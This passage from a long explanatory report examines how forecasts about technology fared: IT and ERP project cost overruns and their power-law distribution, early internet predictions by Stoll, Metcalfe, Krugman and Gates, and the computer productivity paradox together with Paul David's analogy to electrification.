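If every project counts equally, those two figures imply that the other five-sixths came in about 8% under budget on average. The worst sixth alone adds 200 ÷ 6, or about 33 percentage points, to the average, which is more than the whole 27%. A manager who added 27% to every budget would have set aside too much for most projects and far too little for the worst ones.

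Larger samples show the same pattern. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, obtained both cost figures for 4,677 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. According to a summary by the newsletter writer Percival, a 2025 study by the same team covered 5,360 projects.

| Sample | Average overrun | Typical project | Worst projects |
|---|---|---|---|
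| 1,471 IT projects (2011 study) | 27% | Not reported | One in six averaged 200% over |
| 4,677 IT projects (2022 study) | 80% | On budget | The worst cost 280 times its budget |
| 1,612 ERP projects within the 2022 sample | 30% | 10% under budget | The worst cost 80 times its budget |
| 5,360 IT projects (2025 study) | Not reported | Within budget (59% of projects) | 18% averaged 453% over |

A single project can move these averages. The worst ERP project alone adds about five percentage points to the average for all 1,612 projects. The worst project of any kind was a small customization budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. The overrun posed little threat to the business, but the project counts as much in the average as a failed billion-dollar system.

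Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the large overruns follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Above twice the budget, the share of projects that exceed *x* times their budget is proportional to *x*<sup>−1.3</sup>. Of 100 projects that at least double their budget, about 41 reach four times the budget, 16 reach eight times and 5 reach twenty times.

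Their explanation is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one can spread. They simulated a project with 300 components, let one component overrun, and passed the overrun on to every component that depended on it. The simulated overruns also followed a power law, but the team did not test the mechanism on real projects. ERP projects don't fit this explanation well. ERP is designed to link everything together, yet ERP projects had a lower average overrun than the other types. One possible reason is that ERP comes as a package, and the 2025 study suggests that custom-built software may have caused many of the extreme overruns.

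The real record is probably worse than these samples suggest. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached for the 2022 study shared their data, and those firms may be better managed than the rest. The study also left out projects stopped before completion. *Comparative Research on IT Project Failure Rates* (Arcidiacono, 2026) reports counts by the Standish Group, a research firm, in which 19% of IT projects were cancelled or never used, about the same share as in 2015.

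ERP buyers in the 1990s also seem to have done worse than the typical buyer in the 2022 study. INPUT's *Evaluation of Enterprise Application Solutions, U.S.* (1998), a market research report based on interviews at 60 American organizations, found that only 40% of installations finished no more than 10% over budget, while 35% ran more than 25% over. Overruns in the 2022 sample did not shrink over its 13 years, which counts against the idea that companies learned to budget better.

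### Date

Estimates of delay vary too widely to be a safe guide to how late a project normally ran. The 1,471 projects took 55% longer than planned on average, according to Channel Insider's *Out-of-Control IT Projects Can Kill Enterprises* (2011). McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, which used a larger database from the same Oxford research center, put the average delay at only 7% for projects of over $15 million.

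A business case depends more on when savings begin than on when the system is switched on. Hitt and colleagues cite an average of 31 months before benefits started to accrue, ten months longer than the average installation. Suppose a $15 million system is due to save $6 million a year from month 21. Over the first five years it would save $19.5 million, more than it cost. If the savings start in month 31 instead, they total $14.5 million over the same period, leaving the company $500,000 short even though the project met its budget and launch date.

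### Benefit

Benefits missed their forecasts by more than costs did, at least in large projects. McKinsey found that large projects ran 45% over budget and delivered 56% less value than predicted. In the example above, a 56% shortfall would reduce the five-year savings from $14.5 million to $6.4 million. Other studies found that 30% to 75% of new systems disappointed in some way, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Too Much IT Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*. The range is wide mostly because the studies defined disappointment differently.

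A system can fall short of its business case and still be better than no system. To find out whether ERP helped, researchers need to compare firms that bought it with firms that did not. Hitt and colleagues used SAP's sales records to identify about 350 publicly traded American firms that bought its software between 1986 and 1998. They estimated how much a firm should produce given its capital, labor, industry and year, then checked whether ERP buyers produced more.

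The buyers produced 2.3% to 4.2% more, depending on how the researchers measured output. Among large firms, after allowing for the value of their computers, the difference was 1.7% to 2.7%. But successful firms may be more likely to buy ERP, so the researchers also followed the buyers over time. Output net of materials rose by 3.6% during installation and fell by 4.7% when installation ended, leaving it near its starting level. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

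Hitt and colleagues suggest that the gain came before the system was finished because parts of it were already running, or because firms had cut stock and suppliers in preparation. The dip after completion is easier to explain, because staff were learning new routines. MIT Sloan Management Review describes such dips as common and cites Andrew McAfee's study of one American manufacturer, whose deliveries got worse just after the switch but within months were better than before.

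Hitt and colleagues could not see whether the average buyer recovered in the same way, because their data ended in 1998, soon after most installations. Investors seem to have expected a recovery, since the buyers' market value relative to their assets was about 8% higher at completion than before the project. There is some reason for caution, because SAP supplied the data and one of the researchers was his university's liaison with SAP, although the researchers did report the dip as well as the gains.

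Two later studies also used comparison groups. In 2003 James Hunton and colleagues matched 63 firms that had adopted ERP with similar firms that had not. Over three years the adopters earned better returns, but only because the other firms' results got worse while theirs held steady. In 2007 Kevin Hendricks and colleagues examined 186 announced ERP projects and found some improvement in profits but none in stock returns, so investors' early optimism does not seem to have paid off. Together, the studies suggest a modest average benefit, well short of the transformation the sales literature described.

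The individual promises fared differently:

- **Lower stock** has the best support. In Hitt and colleagues' data, ERP buyers turned over their inventory about 8% faster than other firms.
- **Fewer staff** is uncertain. Buyers had higher sales per employee, but a firm can achieve that by outsourcing work as well as by needing fewer people.
- **Faster closing of accounts** happened at firms such as Fujitsu, but the evidence is mostly individual success stories.
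- **One version of the data** often failed. Half of the organizations INPUT surveyed used several products instead of a single system. Years later, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Enterprise Software* described ERP systems in large organizations as patchworks of 50 or more databases.

More integration did not always bring more benefit. Firms that installed every main group of SAP modules were slightly less productive than firms that installed all of them except project management.

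### Hershey and Cisco

In 1999, the chocolate maker Hershey replaced its ordering and delivery systems with software from SAP and two other suppliers. The new system went live in July, three months late, just as shops were ordering for Halloween. Hershey could not ship $100 million worth of candy in time, and its quarterly earnings fell by 18.6%, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier. Hershey's managers partly blamed the late installation for the company's missed earnings target.

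The drug wholesaler FoxMeyer is a more famous failure, but the evidence about it is weaker. According to strategy+business, a consultancy's magazine, FoxMeyer spent more than $100 million on ERP software and could then process only 2.4% of the overnight orders its old system had handled. The company went bankrupt, and much of the case against the software comes from its trustees, who sued the suppliers for damages.

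Cisco, which makes network equipment, had a much better experience. A Harvard Business School case study records that Cisco's board approved $15 million for an Oracle system, which went live in January 1995 after nine months, on schedule and within budget. But the system at first crashed about once a day, and the share of orders shipped on time dropped from 95% to about 75%. It took roughly three months to stabilize. Cisco had bought the hardware based on a promised level of performance, so the supplier had to pay for the extra capacity.

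### Forecasts of the ERP market

SAP's sales rose from less than $500 million in 1992 to about $3.3 billion in 1997, or roughly 46% a year. Analysts expected the boom to continue. In 1999 AMR Research, which followed the software industry, forecast that the ERP market would reach $66.6 billion by 2003, nearly four times its size in 1998. By AMR's later count, the market was only about $25 billion in 2005, so a forecast of no change from 1998 would have been much closer.

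SAP's accounts show the same pattern. Its revenue grew by just over 60%, from €4.3 billion in 1998 to €7.0 billion in 2003, but fell in 2003 itself.

INPUT forecast that American spending on services for ERP and similar software would grow from $9.9 billion in 1997 to $22.5 billion in 2000. It gave the year-2000 problem as the first reason for the growth, yet its figures imply that growth would rise from 29% in 1999 to 33% in 2000, when that reason would disappear. SAP's worldwide revenue grew by only about 18% in 1999, less than half the previous year's rate. SAP's revenue covers a different market, but it suggests that growth slowed earlier than INPUT expected.

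The analysts mistakenly extrapolated from first-time purchases. By the late 1990s, over 60% of multinational companies had installed ERP. The remaining customers were mostly smaller firms that bought smaller systems, and many large firms had bought early to get ahead of the year 2000 date change. The 2001 recession then made matters worse.

### Did buyers believe the promises?

Vendors and consultants both profited from optimistic forecasts. Consultants received most of the money spent on a typical project, earned more if it ran late, and could sell further work when the benefits failed to appear. Researchers working for Deloitte Consulting interviewed people at 62 large companies in 1998 and concluded that going live was only "the end of the beginning", according to CIO's *Catching the Second Wave*. The observed delay in benefits supports that view. But the original forecast can never be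 shown to be wrong if the benefits are always expected after one more round of improvement.

Pessimists can also have commercial interests. McKinsey published its figures on overruns and missing benefits in an article promoting its own method for avoiding these problems.

Whether the promises came true matters little if buyers discounted them, and some clearly did. Air Products, an industrial gas company, watched its competitors install ERP and decided the cost might force it to raise prices, so it kept its old systems. Compaq bought ERP but wrote its own software for forecasting and order management because it did not want to work exactly as its rivals did. Other companies may have cared little about the promised savings, since they mainly wanted to replace programs that could not handle the year 2000.

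Other evidence suggests that many buyers were not skeptical enough. INPUT found that past installations had taken 19 months on average, but buyers expected their own to take 16. Budgets in the 2022 study usually included a reserve of no more than 15%. Organizations negotiated these budgets internally, and a manager who wants approval has a reason to keep the estimate low. Cutter Consortium (2003) thought that the promise of ERP had always been "too grand" and that experienced businesspeople should have known better, but that many had found it seductive.

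Even a sceptical buyer could easily plan only for a typical overrun. A 15% reserve is enough for the typical project but almost useless for one that triples in cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise executives to ask whether their company could survive if its largest technology project ran 400% over budget and delivered only a quarter to a half of the expected benefits.

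## Which forecasts about the internet came true?

Most forecasts that the internet would spread came true, and so did many about what people would do on it, though often years later than predicted. Forecasts of how it would change trust, politics and cities were much less accurate. Some sceptics whom people now mock were wrong about shopping and newspapers but right about how people would argue online.

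### What people predicted from 1990 to 1995

The fullest record of early internet forecasts is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people. Researchers there compiled it in 2003 with funding from Pew. They modeled it on a 1983 study of early forecasts about the telephone, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*.

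The researchers spent a month listing 200 well-known internet figures, then eight months searching books, newspapers and websites for predictions about the internet's future by those people and anyone else. They kept whatever predictions they found, so the collection doesn't depend on famous quotations. But it isn't a random sample, and Elon University says that Bill Gates of Microsoft and Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The researchers chose not to mark predictions right or wrong, so the collection doesn't show what share came true.

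Elon University later compared the collection with 14 statements about life in 2014. It judged that the commentary of the early 1990s leaned towards 12 of them and was divided on the other two, which concerned secure online voting and whether the internet would polarize politics. The forecasters expected larger social networks, more trust and more civic involvement, but also more surveillance, more extremist groups and attacks on the network itself. Agreement this broad is weak evidence of skill, because people who expect things to stay the same seldom publish predictions saying so.

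Janna Quitney Anderson reports in *Imagining the Internet* (2005) that most forecasters viewed the internet favorably. Many predicted that something would disappear, and her list includes taxes, books, the CD, the recording industry, television, email, mainframes, copyright, big corporations, political parties, conventional schools, commuting and large cities. Thirty years later, only the CD has come close, with American shipments down by more than 95% since 2000.

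The forecasts that name a number, a date or at least a direction of change are the easiest to check. These examples cover different subjects and don't show what share of all forecasts came true.

| Forecast | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt of Sun Microsystems, 1995 | Viruses will be an extremely serious problem within a few years | Right; the ILOVEYOU virus infected millions of computers in 2000 |
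| Negroponte, 1995 | Italy will have far better multimedia networks than the US by 2000 | Wrong; Telecom Italia abandoned its cable plan in 1997 |
| George Gilder, technology writer, 1994 | Networked computers will unseat the mass media within ten years | Wrong; American households watched more television in 2004 than in 1994 |
| US government task force, 1993 | Telecommunications could cut health costs by $36–100 billion a year | No visible saving; health spending rose from about 13% of GDP to 17% by 2014 |
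| Carlton Fitzpatrick, federal police trainer, 1995 | Networks will feed hate crimes, which will increase | Incidents reported to the FBI were lower in 2014 than in 1995, then rose |

The health forecast may have been less wrong than it looks, since costs could have risen even faster without computers. Hate crime figures depend on which police forces report them.

### Users and online sales

The internet had about 14 million users in 1993, 361 million in 2000 and nearly two billion in 2010, according to Quartz. Anyone who expected it to remain a tool for researchers was wrong within a few years. Growth exceeded most projections, Quartz says, but some enthusiasts predicted too much. Negroponte forecast a billion users by 2000, nearly three times the actual number, and the billionth user arrived in about 2005.

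In *Being Digital* (1995), Negroponte noted that the number of internet users was growing by 10% a month. If that continued, it would exceed the world's population by 2003, which he called impossible. Growth of 10% a month would more than triple the number of users each year. Between 1993 and 2000 it actually grew by about 59% a year, which still multiplied it by 26.

Online retail sales grew more slowly than the consultancy Forrester forecast. In 1999 it predicted that American sales would reach $184 billion in 2004, but the Census Bureau counted about $70 billion that year, or 2% of all retail sales. Part of the gap arises because Forrester usually included travel bookings and the Census Bureau doesn't, but even a Forrester survey that included travel put the 2004 total at only $141 billion. By the Census Bureau's measure, online sales passed $184 billion in 2011, seven years later than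 predicted, and made up about 16% of retail sales by 2024.

The boldest forecasts were for online sales between businesses. Early in 2000, just before technology shares crashed, Forrester forecast that these sales would reach $2.7 trillion in the United States in 2004. Gartner forecast $7.3 trillion worldwide, up from $145 billion in 1999, which meant more than doubling every year, on average, for five years. The Census Bureau later counted roughly $1.8 trillion of electronic sales by American manufacturers and wholesalers in 2004.

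That total makes Forrester's forecast look better than it was, because it includes orders over the private computer links that large firms had used since the 1980s, which the forecast excluded. Forrester had also expected about half the trade to pass through new online marketplaces, and most of those closed within a few years. Businesses did start ordering by computer, but mainly from suppliers they already knew.

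### Travel agents, newspapers and shops

Many writers in the 1990s expected the internet to remove middlemen by letting buyers deal directly with sellers. Travel agents are the clearest case. The United States had about 124,000 of them in 2000 and 74,000 in 2014. Airlines had begun to cut agents' commissions in 1995, before many people booked online, and the attacks of September 2001 reduced travel. But the airlines could abolish most commissions in 2002 partly because they now had websites. The agents who remained mostly sold cruises, business travel and complicated trips.

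The internet hurt newspapers more by taking their advertising than by taking their readers, though forecasters had mostly asked whether people would read news on a screen. In 1993 the novelist Michael Crichton wrote in *Wired* that the mass media would probably vanish within ten years, but in 2003 American newspapers were still highly profitable. Their classified advertising, worth almost $20 billion in 2000, then moved to cheaper or free websites, and by 2012 it had fallen by about three-quarters. Newspapers' newsroom staff fell from 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020.

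Shops held up better. American retail employment grew by 1.15% a year between 1980 and 2018, although its share of service jobs fell from 21% to 15%, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Most of that growth came before online shopping was common. Between 2000 and 2018 retail employment stagnated, rising by only about 3% while the population grew by 16%, and some trades, such as bookshops and video rental, shrank badly.

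### The death of distance

The journalist Frances Cairncross published *The Death of Distance* in 1997. Her central claim was that distance would soon stop determining the cost of electronic communication, and this came true. A video call from London to Sydney now costs no more than one across the street.

Others went further and predicted that location would stop mattering. Gilder called big cities "leftover baggage from the industrial era" in 1995, but New York grew from 7.3 million people in 1990 to 8.8 million in 2020. Distance also continued to reduce trade in goods. In 2008 Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head combined 1,467 estimates from 103 papers and found that countries 10% farther apart trade about 9% less. The effect had grown stronger in the middle of the 20th century and had not weakened since.

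The internet may even have favored places that were already ahead. Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein (2012) studied American counties between 1995 and 2000 and found that businesses' advanced use of the internet was associated with faster wage growth in only about 6% of them. Those counties already had high incomes, large populations and many skilled workers. Forecasters who predicted the end of cities had considered that cheap communication lets a firm serve distant customers from anywhere, but not that it also lets a firm in an expensive city serve customers elsewhere.

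### Clifford Stoll

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had once tracked down a hacker, attacked these enthusiasts in *Newsweek* in February 1995. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints the article as "Why the Internet Will Fail", but in the original headline *Newsweek* claimed only that cyberspace would never be nirvana. Stoll had used computer networks for two decades and complained that people were overselling them.

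Clifford Stoll's worst forecasts were about business. He mocked the idea that people would order airline tickets and reserve restaurant tables online, both of which became routine. He also argued, in a passage that Elon University records, that the network had no trustworthy way to send money and lacked "a most essential ingredient of capitalism: salespeople". He was nearly right about payment in early 1995, but encrypted card payments were already being developed. Customer reviews and easy returns later replaced much of what salespeople did.

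Stoll also wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher. Quartz counts both claims as wrong. The newspaper claim was wrong for most readers, but schools still employ teachers, and during the pandemic many children learned badly without one in the room. Stoll also doubted that working from home would replace offices, and for the next 25 years few people worked from home.

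Clifford Stoll's best forecasts were about the quality of what people would find online. He called the internet a wasteland of unfiltered data and complained that a search for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar took 15 minutes and still failed. Search engines now find such dates easily, but unreliable data remains a problem. In his 1995 book *Silicon Snake Oil*, he wrote that extreme messages often polarized online debate and drowned out serious discussion.

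Clifford Stoll wrongly treated the internet's faults in 1995 as permanent. WJC (2018) points out in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* that Stoll's book contained little about the World Wide Web, which became popular that year. Stoll later called his article a howler.

### Robert Metcalfe

Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for linking office computers, wrote in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. He gave 11 reasons. One, according to an extract at Elon University, was that the network handled overloads badly and flat monthly fees couldn't pay for new capacity. Others were that investors would tire of covering losses and that security breaches would drive serious users away.

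Metcalfe's forecast of an internet collapse was specific enough to be proved wrong. He expected a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users would lose a billion hours of service. In *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997), he conceded that the largest outage of 1996 had reached only 118 million hours, when roughly 6.2 million subscribers to the internet provider AOL lost service for 19 hours. He kept a promise to eat his collapse column in front of about 1,000 people.

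In *Was Bob a year too early?* (1997), the network engineer Scott Bradner gave the best reason why the forecast failed. The internet is a collection of separate providers, so one can break down while the others keep working. A gigalapse, or a loss of one billion user-hours, was also unlikely because of its size. If the internet had 50 million users in 1996, it would have been equivalent to all of them losing service for 20 hours.

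Metcalfe said he stood by his warning, and some of it holds up. Investors stopped covering losses in 2000, later than he had predicted, and many internet and telecoms firms then went bankrupt. The network kept running on the cables they had laid. Gigalapses have also happened, as in October 2021, when Facebook and its sister services went down for about six hours. Multiplying those hours by about 3 billion users, the same method that gives AOL's figure, yields about 18 billion lost hours, but the internet didn't collapse.

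### Paul Krugman

The economist Paul Krugman predicted in the magazine *Red Herring* in 1998 that the internet's growth would "slow drastically". He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

Krugman disputed Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value rises with the square of its number of users. The law is based on the number of possible connections between users. Ten users can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950. He argued that most of these pairs are worthless because most people have nothing to say to each other.

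Krugman was probably right that Metcalfe's law overstates how quickly a network's value grows. In 2006 Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly proposed that value grows roughly with *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of users. If a network grows from one million to two million users, its value quadruples under Metcalfe's law but increases only 2.1 times under their formula. Even so, value still grows faster than the number of users. People had plenty to say to a few hundred others, and they also used the internet to search, shop and watch videos, which Krugman's argument left out.

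The number of internet users rose from under 200 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005, and by then whole industries, including music, had changed. Krugman's best defence is that American productivity growth slowed after about 2004. He has since said that he meant the article to be provocative and that he has no special expertise in technology.

### Bill Gates

Gates's *The Road Ahead* (November 1995) described a "wallet PC", a pocket computer that would show messages and schedules, store photographs, find its owner's position by satellite and connect wirelessly to the network. This is close to a modern smartphone. Gates also predicted that viewers would choose any program at any time instead of following a schedule, and they now do.

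The software engineer Dan Luu, who has graded many futurists, found the overall vision in *The Road Ahead* (1995), by Bill Gates and his colleagues, strikingly accurate but the timing of its predictions too vague to score. Vague timing makes a forecast much easier to get right. The iPhone arrived 12 years after the book predicted a "wallet PC", and a reader who had started a company to build one in 1996 would almost certainly have failed, as several makers of pocket computers did.

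Gates was less accurate about who would build all this. He expected telephone and cable companies to run an "information highway" into homes through set-top boxes, and he treated the internet as an early step towards it. Like Stoll, he underrated the web in 1995, but he rewrote much of the book for a second edition a year later to put the internet at the center.

### Trust, politics and loneliness

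In autumn 2004 Pew and Elon asked internet experts to respond to 14 statements describing 2014. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports 1,286 responses. The sample was not random, since the organizers invited people by email and asked them to pass the survey on. The organizers wrote the statements themselves, to provoke reactions.

The best-known statement in Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* held that the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and that this would "enhance trust in society". Experts were asked to respond to this forecast and did not write it themselves. Only 39% agreed, 20% disagreed and 27% challenged it, the highest share of challenges for any statement. Many accepted that social networks would grow but rejected the claim about trust. The lawyer Peter Shane commented that trust might not grow if untrustworthy information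 spread as well. The researcher Robert Lunn doubted that the telephone had increased trust, although it had enlarged social networks.

The doubters were right. By 2014 the typical American Facebook user had about 200 friends on the site. In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, about a third of respondents said in the mid-2000s that most people can be trusted, and slightly fewer said so in 2014. The decline began in the 1970s, so the internet can't have started it.

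| Statement about 2014 | Agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A devastating attack on the information network or the power grid | 66% | None in the United States |
| More surveillance through networked devices, and more arrests from it | 59% | Happened, mainly through phones |
| Most students spend part of the school day in virtual classes | 57% | Did not happen |
| People share creative work online and it gains wide attention | 54% | Happened |
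| 90% of Americans have much faster connections at home | 52% | About 70% had broadband |
| Most users can still copy digital products easily | 50% | Happened, though streaming made copying less attractive |
| Civic involvement rises substantially | 42% | Volunteering fell from 29% to 25% of adults |
| Larger social networks raise trust | 39% | Networks grew, trust did not |
| People filter out opposing views, which deepens polarization | 32% | Polarization rose; the cause is disputed |
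| Most American votes are cast online | 32% | Almost none were |

On average, 54% of the experts agreed with the three statements that came true, and 50% agreed with the five that clearly failed, so their level of agreement barely predicted which statements would come true. They did better at ranking institutions by how much the internet would change them, placing news and publishing first and religion last.

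Forecasts of the internet's effects can be hard to judge even afterwards, as polarization shows. Pew found that the share of Americans with consistently liberal or consistently conservative opinions rose from 10% to 21% between 1994 and 2014. But Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2017) found that polarization had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. In contrast, when Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, those users' political views became somewhat less polarized. The internet probably contributed to polarization without being its main cause.

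Findings on loneliness reversed in a similar way. In 1995 Robert Kraut, a psychologist studying how families in Pittsburgh used the internet, said it could narrow people's interests or widen them and that he didn't know which effect would be stronger. In 1998 his team reported that heavier users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the team followed up with most of the same people a few years later, these effects had largely disappeared.

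Forecasters who worried about inequality mostly feared that poor people would be left offline. In the United States, the gap in internet use between rich and poor narrowed. About a third of adults in households earning under $30,000 were online in 2000, compared with 86% in 2021.

### Why adoption was easier to foresee

Adoption forecasts held up better than forecasts of social effects mainly because they got the direction right, though many of their numbers were badly wrong. Forecasters could see that computers and connections were getting cheaper every year, and they had growth rates to extend. They had no similar trend for social effects. The same network can introduce strangers and isolate neighbors, and which effect is larger depends on how people use it and how companies make money from it.

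The experts' own experience probably misled them too. About half of the 2004 respondents had been online before 1993, when the network was small and its users were mostly academics and enthusiasts. In a later Pew and Elon survey of nearly 900 experts and other keen users, 85% said the internet had improved their own social relations and would continue to (Pew Research Center, 2010). Their experience is weak evidence about a network with billions of users, some of whom use it to commit fraud.

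In one survey, 81% of experts agreed that the internet would make people more intelligent by 2020. Looking back on that survey in Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), the futurist Jamais Cascio said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He said he and his colleagues had thought of the internet as a way to get information, when people mostly wanted it for dealing with one another.

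### What few people mentioned

Some of the most important outcomes are hard to find in the early forecasts. Fox and colleagues asked experts what had surprised them since the mid-1990s, and the answers included the web itself, search engines, blogs and the amount of spam. The topic headings in Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database* cover pornography, gambling and libel but not misinformation or the dominance of a few large companies. This is only suggestive, because predictions about either could be filed under other headings.

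A few companies won most of the internet's users, though several prominent forecasters had thought such dominance impossible. Gilder expected a network with "no center at all". The lawyer Peter Huber wrote in 1995 that computer and communications monopolies "will not be seen again in our lifetime". In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. Gilder and Huber had reasoned, correctly, that anyone could connect to the network. But open access did not prevent dominance, because people prefer the search engine with the best results and the social network their friends already use.

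A few people foresaw some of this. Lawrence Grossman, a former president of NBC News, predicted in 1995 that faking grassroots opinion would become a mainstream business. The same year, Justin Hall, a student who kept one of the first online diaries, warned that advertisers would know users well enough to manipulate them and that people would end up hating the internet and themselves. Neither gave a date more exact than "the next century", and a reader in 1995 had no obvious reason to believe them over the hundreds of others making predictions.

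## Did computers raise productivity when and as much as expected?

Computers raised American productivity growth, but mainly between about 1995 and 2004. The surge began more than forty years after the first commercial computers went on sale and ended sooner than most optimists expected.

### Solow's remark

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was reviewing a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, in a piece titled *We'd Better Watch Out*. Cohen and Zysman claimed that programmable machines had brought a revolution, but added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a "cop-out" and pointed out that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan.

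The productivity slowdown behind Solow's remark was severe. According to Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, labor productivity, or output per hour, grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year afterwards. That drop lengthens the time output per hour takes to double from 24 years to 63. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more labor or more capital, fell from 1.9% to 0.2% a year.

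Meanwhile, computing power in the American economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970, according to Brynjolfsson's *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993). Economists call this combination of slow productivity growth and rapid growth in computing power the productivity paradox. They have never fully explained why productivity growth slowed. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who thought the slowdown was "not a computer problem". Even if computers did not cause it, economists still had to explain why so much computing power had not sped growth up again.

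### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting divides the growth of labor productivity among its sources:

growth in output per hour = sum over each kind of capital of (its share of income × its growth per hour worked) + improvement in labor quality + growth in total factor productivity.

A capital good's income share is the part of national income that it earns for its owners. The method assumes that this share also measures how much output rises when firms get more of that capital. Labor quality rises when the workforce becomes better educated or more experienced. Growth in total factor productivity is the growth that changes in capital and labor don't account for.

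Suppose income from computers makes up 2% of national income, and the amount of computer capital per hour worked grows by 25% a year. Computers then add 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If output per hour is growing by 2% a year, computers account for a quarter of that growth.

That calculation covers only the benefit of having more computers to work with. It excludes gains that count as total factor productivity, such as when computer makers learn to build faster machines for the same cost, or when an insurer uses computers to reorganize its work and gets more out of all its staff and equipment. Each gain is counted in the industry where it occurs.

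### Were there too few computers?

Computers were a much smaller part of the economy in the 1980s than they seemed. Triplett reports estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that computers accounted for only 0.9% of income in 1993 and added about 0.2 percentage points a year to output growth between 1980 and 1992. When Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers were far more profitable than other equipment, the figure rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 points. Including software and the workers who used the computers gave 0.4 points a year for 1987–93.

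Labor productivity growth had fallen by 1.8 percentage points after 1973, so computers could not have made up for the loss. Brynjolfsson reached the same conclusion with a rougher calculation. The stock of information technology, built up over about 30 years, was worth about 10% of a year's national output. At a return of 20%, it would have raised output by 2% in total, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which was too little to detect in a five-trillion-dollar economy.

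This explains most of the computer part of the paradox in the 1970s and 1980s. It also implied that the contribution would grow as firms bought more computers. In 1993 Brynjolfsson wrote that, at the growth rates of the time, the effect on total output should become noticeable "in the near future if computers are productive".

### Was output mismeasured?

More than 70% of private American investment in computers went into trade, finance and other services, where output is hard to measure. Official figures omitted the value of conveniences such as withdrawing cash at midnight. Brynjolfsson noted that cash machines could even lower measured productivity, because their users write fewer checks. In 1988 Martin Baily and Robert Gordon identified official practices that understated productivity growth in finance, insurance and real estate. Correcting them added 2.3 percentage points a year to the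 sector's growth between 1973 and 1987.

But such measurement errors could explain the slowdown only if they had become much worse after 1973, and Triplett found little evidence that they had. Services' share of the economy had grown gradually, whereas the slowdown was abrupt. Economists who devised better measures of bank output did not find faster growth. Kevin Stiroh found that industries' total factor productivity growth fell as they used more computers, even in stone, clay and glass, where output is not known to be especially hard to measure.

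Triplett also doubted the widespread impression that innovation had sped up. The average American grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products in the second period than in the first, but the growth rate fell from about 6% a year to 3.5%. Productivity growth is also a rate, so an economy has to produce more new things every year to keep it constant.

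Mismeasurement probably hid some of what computers contributed, but not enough to explain the paradox.

### Did firms gain only at each other's expense?

Computers can be profitable for their buyers without adding to national output. Suppose two shops each have 100 customers, and one buys software that helps it win ten customers from the other. Its sales rise by 10%, its rival's fall by 10%, and total sales stay the same. Brynjolfsson thought this might be common, because firms used computers heavily for marketing and for getting information before their competitors.

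If computers failed to raise national productivity mainly because the firms that bought them gained at others' expense, those firms should have done well. Early studies found that they gained little. Gary Loveman studied 60 business units and found that information technology added almost nothing to their output. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt estimated that manufacturers got back about 80 cents for each extra dollar they spent on it. Then in 1996 Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt examined 367 large firms and found very high returns, which fits the idea that buyers gained at others' expense. But it fits equally well with the explanation that investment in computers was too small for even high returns to raise the national total much.

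The surge after 1995 settled most of the argument, because national productivity could not have risen if firms had only been taking business from one another. Firms probably were doing only that in some activities, such as stock trading, where a study Triplett cites concluded that better information mostly changed who received the profits.

### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David offered a more hopeful explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He argued that a technology with uses throughout the economy has its full effect on productivity only after firms have reorganized their work around it, and that electricity had taken about forty years to reach that point.

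In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine. Many of the first factories to adopt electricity used electric motors to turn the same shafts, so they kept the old layout and saved little. Later, manufacturers fitted each machine with its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this change to between 1880 and 1930, and concludes that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same labor and capital.

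David later gave the dates for electrification in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share passed 50% only in the 1920s. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (1999), which David wrote with Gavin Wright, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for more than 25 years and then by about 6% a year from 1919 to 1929.

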